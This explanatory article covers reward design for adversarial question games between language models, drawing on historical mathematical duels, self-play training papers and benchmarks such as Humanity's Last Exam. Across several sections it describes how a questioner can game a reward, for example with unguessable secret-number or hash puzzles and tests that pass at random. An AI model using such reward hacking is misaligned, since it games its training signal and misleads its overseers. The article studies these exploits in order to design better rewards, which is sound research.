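# Reward Design for Questioners and Answerers in Adversarial Question-Asking Games

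## What are the two roles, and what makes a question a good one?

In an adversarial question-asking game, one player sets questions, another answers them, and the rules usually reward the setter when the other player fails. Researchers now run such games between language models, but the form is old. In a famous match in Venice in 1535, Antonio Maria Fior, an arithmetic teacher, challenged another teacher, Niccolò Tartaglia, to a mathematical duel. History News Network's *A Mathematical Duel in 16th Century Venice (Excerpt)*, an extract from a book by Fabio Toscano, describes the terms. Each man lodged thirty problems with a notary and had forty or fifty days to solve the other's set. Whoever solved more would win, and each man owed the price of a lavish dinner for every problem he gave up on. Tartaglia solved all thirty of Fior's problems in about two hours, while Fior solved none of Tartaglia's.

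Fior's choice of questions explains much of the result. All thirty came down to one type of equation, which a modern textbook would write as x³ + px = q. One asked for a number that makes six when added to its own cube root. Another asked for the profit on a sapphire that sold for 500 ducats, given that the profit was the cube root of what the seller had paid. Fior had the rule for such equations from his own teacher, Scipione dal Ferro, and Luca Pacioli's well-known treatise called a general rule impossible, so he expected Tartaglia to fail thirty times over. But Tartaglia found the rule on 12 February 1535, according to Katscher, in *How Tartaglia Solved the Cubic Equation*, eight days before the deadline, and the whole set fell at once. His own thirty problems were all of different kinds. He did this on purpose, as he explains in the account that MacTutor's *Tartaglia versus Cardan* reproduces,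 to show that his skill did not rest on one or two private discoveries. (That account is the winner's, and later versions lean on it heavily.)

The questioner sets the questions and is also called the proposer, challenger, conjecturer or author in research papers. The answerer answers them and is usually called the solver. In Venice, a gentlemen's agreement bound the questioner to set only problems that he could solve himself. Zuanne da Coi, an acquaintance of Tartaglia's, had broken it five years earlier by sending Tartaglia problems that da Coi could not solve. Many games with language models make this agreement a rule by requiring the questioner to submit an answer, called the committed answer, with the question.

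A checker or a judge then decides who is right. A checker is a program that decides mechanically. In *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026), models set each other puzzles as short pieces of Python code, and any input that makes the code return "true" is a correct answer. A judge is a person or a model that decides by opinion, and games with questions in ordinary language usually need one. *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses both. A program compares each reply with the committed answer, and if any reply differs, a language model reads the problem and judges whether it has a single well-defined solution. That model rejected only 11 of 570 problems, though it may have missed flaws in others.

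### What people use the games for

*MathDuels* ranks 19 models. Each wrote 30 problems and attempted the other models' problems, and the final rating gave writing and solving equal weight. Other researchers want to use such games for oversight, to help people judge work they cannot easily check themselves. In a debate, for example, two models defend opposing answers before a judge, and each can question the other to try to expose a weak point.

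Much of the work on reward rules, however, comes from training, where a model usually learns by self-play, taking both roles or playing against copies of itself. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes a game in which the questioner plants a bug in a body of code and the answerer tries to repair it. Let s be the solve rate, the share of the answerer's sampled attempts that succeed. The answerer receives +1 for each success and −1 for each failure, for an average of 2s − 1. If some attempts succeed and some fail, the questioner receives 1 − (1 + α)s, where α is a constant, so an easier bug means a higher reward for the answerer and a lower one for the questioner. If no attempt succeeds, the questioner receives a penalty. When α equals 1, the two rewards in the mixed case add up to zero, which makes the game zero-sum, meaning that one player's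 gain is exactly the other's loss. With other values of α, the rewards still move in opposite directions as s changes, but they don't cancel.

This kind of training uses reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts, each attempt gets a number (the reward), and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more frequent. The number may come from human raters, another model or a checker, as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains. Because training responds only to this number, a model can learn to score highly without doing what the reward's designers meant to encourage, which is called reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) treats this as a form of specification gaming, in which a system meets the letter of its objective but misses the purpose. *G-Zero* (2026) guards against a simple case. Its questioner writes a question together with a hint, and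 gets a higher reward the further the hint shifts the answerer's reply. A long text might shift the reply whatever the quality of the hint, so *G-Zero* subtracts a penalty for length.

### Who can answer

To judge whether a questioner is hacking its reward, we need to know what its questions should achieve, and a sensible start is to ask who can answer them. A question that both players can answer does not distinguish between them. In *MathDuels*, roughly 39 per cent of the valid problems were solved by every model that tried them, and Xu and colleagues note that these problems do not help tell the models apart.

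If neither player can answer a question, the answerer's failure shows no difference between them, and neither can mark a reply unless a checker is available. Neither da Coi nor Tartaglia could solve da Coi's problems when he sent them, so the problems could not show which man was better. They did start Tartaglia's work on cubic equations, according to MacTutor's *Niccolò Tartaglia*.

If the answerer can solve a question but the questioner can't, the questioner's committed answer is wrong, and a correct reply will be marked as a mistake unless someone notices. The judge in *MathDuels* guards against this by choosing the right answer from all those submitted and replacing the committed answer if necessary. When the answer is replaced, the questioner gets only limited credit for the problem's difficulty.

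That leaves the questions that only the questioner can answer, which include most of the useful ones. It is hard to keep a questioner asking such questions. *D²Evo* (2026), which describes another training method, warns of drift "toward trivial or unsolvable questions". A trivial question is easy to detect, since every attempt at it succeeds. Failures are much less informative, because an excellent question, a question with a wrong committed answer and a question with no answer can all draw only wrong replies.

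### Genuine gaps and their imitations

A question reveals a genuine knowledge gap when the answerer gets it wrong now, it has a definite answer, and the answerer could get it right with more knowledge or better reasoning. Fior's thirty problems met all three conditions in January 1535, because Tartaglia could not yet solve them, they had exact solutions, and a few weeks later one idea let him solve them all. Four other kinds of question can also draw wrong answers without revealing such a gap.

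An ill-posed question has no correct answer. In one puzzle from *The Token Games*, the solver must find a value that equals zero and whose reciprocal is less than zero. The model that set the puzzle committed to negative zero as its answer. Computer arithmetic distinguishes negative zero from ordinary zero, and under the usual standard this answer would work. But Python raises an error on any division by zero, so no input can succeed. Running the committed answer revealed the flaw immediately. A contradiction or missing condition is harder to catch in ordinary language, since the questioner may be as confident in its committed answer as it would be for a sound question.

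An ambiguous question has several answers, one for each reasonable way of reading it. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (Potash, 2026) describes this problem in a game where models identify a hidden Wikipedia paragraph by asking yes/no questions. The first instructions told the answerer to rely only on the paragraph. Asked whether a Spanish media group was in Europe, the answerer could properly reply no if the paragraph didn't say that Spain is in Europe. A questioner who assumed ordinary knowledge would expect yes. In a pilot of 24 replies, only 21 per cent were yes, when about half should have been. Potash attributed this to the instructions, not the model, and rewrote them.

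"What number am I thinking of?" asks for a private secret. The questioner knows the answer, but the answerer can't reach it through any amount of knowledge or reasoning, and learning it helps with no other question. A model can ask the same kind of question in code by picking a random string, publishing its hash (a fingerprint that is quick to compute and practically impossible to reverse), and asking for the string. The questioner's committed answer will pass any checker. Henniger and Poesia found that the strongest questioners favoured hash and cipher puzzles, and that about half of GPT-5.5's puzzles involved cryptography. Some of these contain a trick that a clever answerer can find, so a cryptographic puzzle is not necessarily a guessing game.

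*WIST* (2026) also falls in a grey area, because its questioner works from a web document that the answerer cannot see. A question about how a disease spreads might still test something the answerer could well know, but asking how many patients the document's third paragraph mentions is almost like asking the answerer to guess a number in someone's head.

The last imitation is a question that needs only more computing time. Another puzzle in *The Token Games* asks for a whole number below 2³², about 4.3 billion, that produces a particular result when a hash function combines it with a fixed block of data. A program could find the number by trying them all, but the data came from the first block of the Bitcoin ledger, and the answerer, Claude Opus 4.7, supplied the number from memory. The same question can therefore require heavy computation from one answerer and recall from another. Xu and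 colleagues tested for this problem by letting answerers run code. On their hardest set of problems, the error rate fell only from 25.0 to 21.1 per cent, which suggests that calculation accounted for a small part of the failures. The test does not rule out that more time spent reasoning would have helped.

### When the questioner lacks the answer

In Twenty Questions the positions reverse. The answerer holds a secret that the questioner has to find, and a good question is one whose answer rules out many possibilities. *Game of Thought* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) makes this a zero-sum game. The opponent picks an item from a list that both players can see, and the questioner asks yes/no questions until only one item fits the replies. The questioner loses a point for each question and the opponent gains one, so the opponent has an incentive to pick an item that is slow to find. Gao, Zhu and colleagues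 (2026) note in *RE-SEARCH*, where models try to find the central idea of a research paper, that a yes/no reply carries at most one bit of information. One bit is enough to halve a set of equally likely candidates. Cui and colleagues prove that if the questioner can ask any yes/no question, splitting the remaining items evenly each time minimizes the worst-case number of questions. A list of 2ᵏ items then takes exactly k questions, so eight items take three.

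A questioner with a limited set of questions may do better by choosing at random. In one example, there are three items ("Oppenheimer", "Alan Turing" and "A Beautiful Mind") and three questions, each of which singles out a different item. If the questioner always asks the same question first, the opponent picks an item that this question doesn't single out, and the game lasts two questions. If the first question is random, it singles out the opponent's item one time in three, whichever item that is, so the game lasts 5/3 questions on average.

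Aiming for even splits, however, encourages awkward questions. The surest way to split a list in half is to name half of its items, as in "Is it item 1 or item 3, but not item 2 or item 4?" Cui and colleagues call long questions of this kind "unnatural" and avoid them by having a language model propose the questions. Potash let the models choose their own questions, and two of the six found a neater way to split the list. With 64 or more paragraphs to choose from, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 used between a fifth and a quarter of their questions to ask about spelling, for instance whether the subject's name begins with a numeral or a letter from A to G. They were also the only two models whose opening questions gained a full bit of information on average. Judged by information alone, these spelling questions are perfect, but they reveal only how the subject's name is spelled. Kimi K3 won the most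 games but GPT-5.6 Sol came fourth, so asking such questions did not guarantee success.

Free-form questions create the opposite problem, because the questioner can simply ask for the answer. In *GuessingGame*, where a model tries to identify a hidden object, Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025) had to ban "What is the object?", since an honest reply would have ended the game on the first turn. With that question banned, the model they tested succeeded in 39.4 per cent of games with free-form questions and 32.1 per cent with yes/no questions.

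## Why does paying the questioner for every wrong answer produce bad questions?

When the questioner knows the answer and the other player has to find it, the simplest way to encourage hard questions is to reward the questioner for each wrong answer. The answerer's reward is the solve rate, s, and the questioner's is 1 − s. The two rewards add up to 1, so the game is zero-sum apart from a constant that doesn't affect either player's choices.

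*Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen et al., 2025) uses this rule to train models that use a search engine. The questioner receives an answer, such as the name of a castle in Devon, searches for facts about it and writes a question that leads to it. The answerer makes five attempts, and each failure adds a fifth of a point to the questioner's reward. The rule is appealing because it needs no separate measure of difficulty and the standard rises automatically as the answerer improves. But it also rewards failures that only look like gaps in the answerer's knowledge.

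### Three questions

Suppose the questioner earns one point for each wrong answer and can choose among three questions. The first is a routine sum that the answerer gets right in 98 per cent of attempts, so it earns the questioner an average of 0.02 points per attempt. The second is a problem that the answerer solves half the time and could learn to solve every time, and it earns 0.5. The third is "What number from 1 to 1,000 am I thinking of?", which the answerer guesses correctly once in 1,000 attempts, and it earns 0.999.

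So the questioner asks the secret-number question every time. Each turn it spends on the half-solved problem instead lowers its reward by 0.499. Even an excellent problem that defeats the answerer in 99 attempts out of 100 earns only 0.99, less than the secret number's 0.999, and the questioner can push the secret number's reward as close to 1 as it likes by widening the range. The answerer earns 0.001 on average whatever it guesses.

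### What training does to the choice

Training mostly worsens the mix of questions. *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (2026) rewards the questioner by the same rule. Its training method subtracts a baseline from each reward and makes a question more likely if the result is positive. Suppose the baseline is the average reward, and the questioner starts by asking the three questions equally often. The average is then 0.506, so the half-solved problem falls slightly below it and becomes rarer. The secret number becomes more common, which raises the average and leaves the other two further below it.

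Bad questions also gain an advantage as the answerer improves. If practice raises the solve rate on the half-solved problem from 0.5 to 0.9, the questioner's reward for it drops from 0.5 to 0.1. The rule is meant to work this way, since the drop should push the questioner to look for the next weakness. But practice doesn't help the answerer guess the secret number, which continues to earn the questioner 0.999. Over time, only questions that the answerer can't learn keep their high reward, so even a questioner that began with good questions will drift towards bad ones.

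Once the questioner settles on questions that can only be guessed, the answerer stops learning anything useful. Lu and colleagues train the answerer on the difference between each attempt's reward and the average for its group of five. If the task is to guess a number from 1 to 1,000, all five attempts fail 99.5 per cent of the time, which makes every difference zero. In the remaining cases, training reinforces whatever reasoning happened to come before a lucky guess.

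A solve rate of zero can't distinguish a very hard question from an impossible one. In *Ask-E*, Pratt, Park and colleagues give two examples of tasks too hard to tell models apart: solving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, and guessing a number between one and a million. A questioner would have earned nearly the full point for either. Better reasoning can't improve a model's chance of guessing the number, but the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis with Anthropic's model Claude in November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026).

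### When the argument holds

The argument assumes that the questioner can ask unlearnable questions, that nothing filters them out, and that training lasts long enough for the questioner to find them. If any of these assumptions is false, rewarding the questioner for every wrong answer may do little harm.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes an older experiment with simulated robots, in which one learning system set tasks for another and was rewarded more the worse the other did. The task-setter pushed on the joints of a hopping robot. Over 300 rounds of training, the researchers loosened the limit on its push from a tenth of the robot's own strength to all of it. At full strength, the task-setter could make hopping impossible, and the robot's score fell to zero for the rest of training.

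In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) study a game in which each question is a Python program with an input, and the answerer predicts the output. The questioner earns 1 − s, where s is the share of the answerer's eight attempts that are correct. In one run, a filter called a data gate admitted a program to training only if it ran and gave the same output twice. The answerer's accuracy on test problems rose from about 14 per cent to 71 per cent. Without the gate, and with both players' rewards unchanged, accuracy fell to 0.2 per cent. The training pool had filled with programs whose output depended on details such as random ordering inside Python or how it displays decimals.

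Pu and colleagues then repeated the comparison in a tiny artificial language where every valid expression gives exactly one whole number, so the questioner could no longer write a question with an ambiguous answer. Without the gate, accuracy fell only slightly, from about 53 per cent to 50, while the gated game reached 61. They conclude that the gate matters more than the choice of reward. However, they tested only a narrow set of rewards, since every questioner in these experiments earned some version of 1 − s. A different kind of reward might lead to fewer bad programs in the first place.

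Lu and colleagues expected problems with the bare game, which they called "easily hacked". They count a question only if the answerer first gets it right using just the questioner's search results, without doing its own searches. A model trained with this check averaged 60.0 on three sets of general questions and 41.6 on four sets that require several linked facts. Trained without the check, the same model averaged 49.5 and 36.7, barely above the 48.2 and 36.5 it scored before any training.

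The length of training matters because untrained questioners mostly write questions that are too easy, not too hard. Pratt and colleagues asked five models to write maths questions that exactly one of two given models would get right. Even for the best questioner, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 44 per cent of the questions were too easy and only 11 per cent too hard. For the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, 71 per cent were too easy. The task gave these questioners no incentive to make both models fail, but training on 1 − s does. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* therefore recommends keeping the questioner close to its original instructions, so that it never reaches its highest-reward strategy.

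### Paying both players for correct answers

One way to remove the conflict is to reward both players with s, the answerer's success rate. The secret-number question then earns the questioner only 0.001, but the problem the answerer solves half the time also earns less than the routine sum, which earns 0.98. An even simpler sum, or a question that contains its own answer, earns the full point. As the answerer gets better at easy questions, the questioner has even less reason to ask harder ones.

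An experiment by Lu and colleagues suggests how rewarding the questioner with s would limit the answerer's progress. When they froze the questioner and trained only the answerer, the answerer soon succeeded in about 90 per cent of attempts. Its scores on two outside tests rose at first and then fell, which they attribute to overfitting, meaning the model had adapted too closely to the questions it kept seeing. Across all seven tests it averaged 44.2, compared with 41.5 before training and 49.5 when the questioner was trained too. This evidence is indirect because the frozen questioner wasn't earning s, but a questioner that was would also have no reason to make its questions harder.

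### Mixing the two payments

Rewarding the questioner partly for failures and partly for successes doesn't make half-solved problems the most rewarding. If w is the weight on failures and s is the answerer's success rate, the questioner earns w(1 − s) + (1 − w)s, which simplifies to w + (1 − 2w)s. This is a straight line in s, so its highest point is always at one end.

| Question | Solve rate | Failures only (w = 1) | w = 0.6 | w = 0.4 | Successes only (w = 0) |
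|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine sum | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Half-solved problem | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Secret number, 1 to 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.001 |

With w at exactly 0.5, every question earns 0.5, so the payment gives the questioner no guidance at all.

Other formulas can give the highest reward to questions of medium difficulty. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a common one, which still gives the questioner 1 − s, but only when some attempts succeed and others fail. With eight attempts, the secret number from 1 to 1,000 now gets an average reward of about 0.007, because all eight guesses usually miss, while the problem solved half the time gets 0.496. But the questioner can raise its reward by shrinking the range. For a number from 1 to 4, at least one of the eight guesses is right about 90 per cent of the time, and the average reward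 is 0.65.

Any reward that depends only on the solve rate has this weakness. It can favour a particular rate, but a sound question and one graded at random earn the same if their solve rates match. The appendix to *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* gives an example from software, where the questioner writes the tests that decide whether a repair has worked. The average reward is highest at a solve rate of around 0.2, so a questioner could maximise it with a test that passes at random one time in five. Requiring the test to give the same verdict on the same code wouldn't help, because the test could compute a random-looking verdict from the text of the code. This strategy is theoretical, and even a very capable model might not find it without knowing how the game worked.

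### What a repair must do

A repair needs information that the solve rate doesn't contain, and it has to secure three things.

A questioner rewarded for every wrong answer can succeed by asking a question that has no definite answer. Lu and colleagues give the example of "Temptations singer", which was meant to lead to Otis Williams. The Temptations, a Motown group, had many singers, but the questioner's search results featured Williams. The answerer could therefore name him when given those documents, but fail when it did its own search. Mixing four unrelated documents into the check that a question can be answered from the questioner's documents made such questions less likely to pass. Pratt and colleagues point out a similar loophole in their own rule, which rewards the questioner when exactly one of two models is right. A questioner that asked both models to call a coin flip would sometimes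 earn the reward by luck, though Pratt and colleagues haven't seen a model do this.

The answerer must also be able to find the answer. A committed answer doesn't guarantee this, as the secret number shows. Evidence that the question is answerable has to come from attempts under other conditions, such as the answerer's attempt with the documents in hand. Dennis and colleagues instead used a second agent and set the task-setter's reward to that agent's best score minus the first agent's average, so an impossible maze gave no reward because both agents failed. After this training, the first agent reached the goal of a test labyrinth in 40 per cent of trials, compared with 10 per cent under the plain rule.

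The payment must also fall as the gap closes, so that the questioner moves on, whereas paying for correct answers would raise it. Paying for every wrong answer meets this condition for any single question that the answerer can learn, but the questioner can exploit one weakness across many questions. If the answerer struggles with long multiplication, an example from the same SWE-RL appendix, the questioner can add digits whenever the answerer improves and keep earning the same payment without testing anything else.

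Putting these conditions into the reward can also cause problems. Lu and colleagues found it inefficient to train the questioner to meet two aims at once: the answerer should solve each question with the documents and fail it without them. They turned the first aim into a filter, giving zero reward for any question that the answerer couldn't solve with the documents. When they instead gave a penalty of 0.1 for each such question, the questioner's output became more random and the share of valid questions fell towards zero. The answerer's reward kept rising, but only because it was practising on a small stock of old questions.

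## What happened when people were paid to write questions that AI models fail?

Before researchers trained models to write hard questions, they paid people to do it. Paying people for questions that a model gets wrong is close to giving a questioner one point per wrong answer. But human writers usually know what a fair question looks like, so their work shows what this rule produces when the questioner mostly means well.

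### Two dollars a batch

Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. A worker read a passage, wrote a question about it and highlighted the answer in the text. A model then answered the question. If its answer shared enough words with the highlighted one, the model won and the worker had to try again. Workers earned two dollars for a batch of up to five questions that beat the model. The researchers did this with three models of increasing strength, BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, and collected 12,000 questions with each.

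The method worked in many ways. The questions relied less on wording copied from the passage and more on paraphrase, comparison and combining several facts. They were also useful for training. After training on 10,000 ordinary questions, RoBERTa scored 22.1 on the questions written to beat it, on a word-overlap scale from 0 to 100. After training on 10,000 adversarial questions instead, it scored 41.0. However, this training also biased the model towards unusual questions, and its score on ordinary ones fell from 82.8 to 72.1. Adding a large set of ordinary questions to the training removed that loss.

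A smaller share of the questions were answerable when people wrote them against stronger models. Bartolo and colleagues gave each question in their test sets to three other workers and counted it as answerable if at least one of them matched the writer's answer. By this measure, 88.0 per cent of the questions written against BiDAF were answerable, compared with 85.4 per cent for BERT and 82.6 per cent for RoBERTa, even though the researchers had screened the writers and reviewed samples of their work. Bartolo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the rejected questions were probably sound but too hard for non-experts.

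Some of the questions' difficulty was also luck. The model had failed every accepted question, but when the researchers retrained it on the same data from different random starts, the new copies got between 11 and 20 per cent of the questions exactly right.

Recruiting better writers helped. Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018), in *Trick Me If You Can*, recruited trivia enthusiasts and showed them what was driving the model's predictions as they wrote. In live matches between people and computers, the questions seemed ordinary to the human players but reliably stumped the computers. Such questions soon become easier for newer models. RoBERTa got 58 per cent of the questions written to fool BiDAF, an older model, exactly right, close to the 63 per cent that an ordinary person managed. Dynabench, a platform that Facebook's AI researchers launched in 2020, addressed this by collecting questions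 in rounds and replacing the target model with stronger ones over time.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The largest test of paid question writing began when leading models passed 90 per cent on MMLU, a popular test of academic knowledge. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, set out to collect harder questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting set of 2,500 public questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. The $500,000 prize pool paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

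The organisers first tested each question on several leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A question that asked for an exact answer passed only if every model failed. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model answered correctly, because that model might have guessed. GPT-4o graded the replies against the answer the contributor had submitted. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

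Beating the models was not enough to win a prize, so this scheme was gentler than a rule that rewards any question the models fail. The organisers chose the winners, and they knew that a question could "merely stump models" without testing advanced knowledge. Reviewers with graduate degrees scored the questions and suggested changes, then the organisers and a group of trained reviewers picked from the best. Under the second-round instructions, questions scored lower if they were hard only because they needed a calculator or a computer program.

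But the reviewers had little time to check the answers. Their instructions estimated three to five minutes per question and did not require them to verify a solution if that would take more than five. They could judge whether a question looked precise, original and advanced, but on the hardest questions they often had to trust the contributor's answer.

The process also let through many obscure questions. In *Asking Good Questions Is Harder Than Giving Great Answers*, Cohen (2025), who has a doctorate in history, describes trying the exam's 16 history questions and getting one right, with help from multiple choice. Four of the questions concerned naval battles, and others were long stories that seemed designed to confuse a model with obscure terms. One historian's score is weak evidence, but checking the answers would not address this complaint, because a question can have a definite, correct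 answer that hardly anyone has reason to know.

### How many of the answers were wrong

In 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, used human reviewers and AI to check the exam's chemistry and biology questions. About 29 per cent had answers that were wrong or misleading when judged against the published literature, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of vetted questions, HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

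The organisers replied in the *Nature* version of their paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). They had asked students from leading American universities to fully solve samples of the questions, and used the results to remove or revise similar ones. After two rounds, they estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4 per cent of the public set. A further review of biology, chemistry and health questions put the figure at about 18 per cent. It rose to 25 per cent if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question, a rule they considered close to FutureHouse's method.

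The organisers gave several reasons to distrust a single reviewer. In some cases, only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the answer. Some multiple-choice questions asked only for the most plausible option, while outside reviewers looked for proof that it was right. Other questions drew on contributors' own experiments, which a literature search might not confirm. This last reason is weaker than the others, because a question whose answer only the contributor can confirm is close to a secret.

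Even at the lowest of these figures, an answerer that never made a mistake would score about 85 per cent if the disputed 15.4 per cent are all wrong.

The organisers have announced a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling. In the meantime, a team at Alibaba has published its own revision, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The team found 668 of the 2,500 questions sound as written, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. These numbers overstate the effect of the errors on scores, because some repairs changed only the written explanation, which isn't used in marking. But GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14 to 52 per cent on the text-only questions where the team had corrected the question or the answer, and from 33 to 43 per cent on the whole text-only exam.

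One corrected question was about speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. It asked how often the drafts should be accepted if the same model does both jobs. The committed answer was less than 100 per cent of the time, because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in the two steps. In theory the rate is exactly 100 per cent, so a model that gave this textbook answer would have been marked wrong.

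Zhai and colleagues used repeated attempts by several models to flag suspicious questions and sometimes to suggest repairs. Human experts made the final decisions, but the corrections may still favour answers the models already gave, so the gains may be somewhat overstated.

### Why the filter collects mistakes

Keeping only the questions that models fail can raise the share with wrong answers, even if no contributor cheats. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions and 50 of them (5 per cent) have a wrong committed answer. Models fail nearly all of those 50, because a correct reply doesn't match the committed answer. If they also fail 20 per cent of the 950 sound questions, 190 of those pass the filter. The exam then contains about 240 questions, and about a fifth of them have wrong answers.

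The problem grows as models improve, even if the writers are just as careful as before:

| Share of sound questions that models fail | Sound questions that pass | Wrong questions that pass | Share of the exam that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 20% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 5% | about 48 | 50 | 51% |
| 1% | about 10 | 50 | 84% |

Reviewers can slow this but not stop it. If they caught half of the wrong answers, the share in the second row would fall from 21 to 12 per cent, and the share in the third row would still be 34 per cent.

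The figures in *Beat the AI* fit this pattern closely. Workers beat BiDAF in 59.4 per cent of their attempts, BERT in 47.1 per cent and RoBERTa in 44.0 per cent. Multiplying each figure by the share of accepted questions that nobody could answer gives 7.2, 6.9 and 7.6 per cent of all attempts. The workers therefore seem to have written unanswerable questions about 7 per cent of the time, whichever model they faced. The stronger models answered more of the sound questions, so unanswerable ones made up a larger share of those accepted. The calculation is rough, since it counts every question that the three checkers missed as unanswerable.

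A similar estimate for Humanity's Last Exam suggests that contributors who were right 97 per cent of the time could have produced the organisers' 15.4 per cent disagreement rate. If 15.4 per cent of the 13,000 questions that beat the models had wrong answers, that would be about 2,000 questions, or 3 per cent of the 70,000 attempts. The estimate assumes that review removed good and bad questions in equal proportion, and it ignores repeated attempts at the same question.

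The same effect can be used to find errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a check on 73 multiple-choice questions from existing statistics exams. The researchers reread only the questions that at most one model had answered correctly, and found two with wrong answers in the answer key, both from the same high-school exam. The other questions with very low scores were hard, depended on an image or referred to another question. When nearly every model fails a question, it is therefore better to recheck it than to delete it. This check can't find a wrong committed answer if several models give the same one.

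### Counting only what skilled people can answer

*Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2024) uses human answers to tell hard questions from faulty ones. Under its measure, AdvScore, a question is adversarial only if skilled people tend to get it right and skilled models tend to get it wrong.

It builds on item response theory, a method from exam design. From a table of who answered what, the method estimates a skill for each person or model, and a difficulty and a discriminability for each question. An answerer whose skill equals the question's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of getting it right. Discriminability is how sharply that chance changes with skill. AdvScore then takes three steps:

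1. Subtract the skilled models' chance of a correct answer from the skilled people's chance. "Skilled" means above the average of their own group.
2. Divide the result by one plus the disagreement among experts, meaning people at least one standard deviation above average. Disagreement is the average distance of their chances from the group's mean.
3. Multiply by one plus the question's discriminability, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

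Suppose skilled people have an 80 per cent chance of answering a question correctly and skilled models have a 40 per cent chance. If disagreement is 0.1 and discriminability is 0.5, the score is (0.8 − 0.4) ÷ (1 + 0.1) × (1 + 0.5), or about 0.55. The secret-number question scores almost zero because people can't guess the number either. A question with a wrong committed answer also scores almost zero if people and models both give the right answer, because both are marked wrong.

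The penalty for disagreement never removes more than a third of the score, because the average distance from the mean can't exceed 0.5 when every value lies between 0 and 1. Average disagreement ranged from only 0.01 to 0.11 across the four datasets that Sung and colleagues measured, so most of the protection against bad questions comes from the first step.

Of the four datasets, the trivia questions of Wallace and colleagues scored 0.13 and AdvQA, a new set that Sung and colleagues built, scored 0.31. The other two had negative scores, which means that models did better than people. FM2, a set of claims to fact-check, scored −0.07, and Bamboogle, a set of two-step general knowledge questions, scored −0.21. The trivia questions had the highest score against the models of 2020, but their score then fell sharply. AdvQA's score fell least up to 2024, the last year measured.

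To build AdvQA, the researchers first tried crowdworkers, who often wrote ambiguous questions such as "Who led the final siege of Constantinople?" They then turned to expert trivia writers. The writers submitted 399 questions, an editor filtered them, and eight teams of trivia experts played against models and flagged faults. Only 182 questions survived. One that fooled the models asks which play you get if you take four away from a group that includes Barnard and Smith. (The two are among the Seven Sisters colleges, so the answer is *Three Sisters*.)

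The competition awarded prizes based on AdvScore, with a total of $1,100 in gift cards for the trivia experts. This is the closest any of these projects came to paying questioners for something better than a model's failure. But no comparison group earned prizes for failures alone, so the good results may be due more to the writers and editors than to the payment rule. The researchers also computed the scores only after the writing was over, so nobody could learn to exploit them.

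AdvScore also depends on expert answers, which are slow and expensive to collect. Because it measures the gap between people's and models' performance, a question that both skilled people and models fail scores near zero, even if it has a definite answer that either could learn.

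## Does it help to make the questioner answer its own question?

Using expert players to check whether a question is fair is slow and expensive. A cheaper check is to have the questioner answer it. When Fior and Tartaglia set each other problems in Venice, only a gentlemen's agreement stopped them from choosing ones they couldn't solve themselves. Several games between language models replace that agreement with a scoring rule based on whether the questioner can answer its own question.

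*The Token Games* has the plainest version. The questioner submits each puzzle, a piece of Python code, with an input that should solve it. A program tries that input before the opponent sees the puzzle, and the round ends in one of three ways:

| Questioner's own answer | Opponent's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Not needed | The opponent scores a point |
| Works | Works | Draw |
| Works | Fails | The questioner scores a point |

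The players then swap roles.

### What the rule removes

Let q be the probability that the questioner's committed answer works, and f the probability that the opponent fails when that answer works. The questioner scores a point with probability qf and gives one away with probability 1 − q, so on average it gains qf − (1 − q) points on the opponent.

A puzzle with no solution has q = 0, so the questioner loses a full point every time it asks one. Under the plain rule of one point per wrong answer, the same puzzle was among the best it could ask. The questioner also loses points on average when it asks puzzles that are too hard for itself. Even when the opponent is certain to fail, the questioner must be more than 50 per cent likely to be right to gain points on average. If the opponent would fail one time in five, the questioner must be right more than 83 per cent of the time.

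The rule also penalizes questions graded by chance, which a questioner can use to exploit any reward that depends only on the solve rate. Suppose a puzzle's code ignores its input and returns "true" with probability p. Then q = p and f = 1 − p, so the average gain is −(1 − p)², which is negative unless p = 1.

Making the questioner answer its own question doesn't rule out trivial puzzles, because they always end in a draw. A questioner that is unsure of its own arithmetic does best by asking only these. *The Token Games* tries to discourage this by instructing the questioner to make the puzzle as hard as it can.

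### 918 duels

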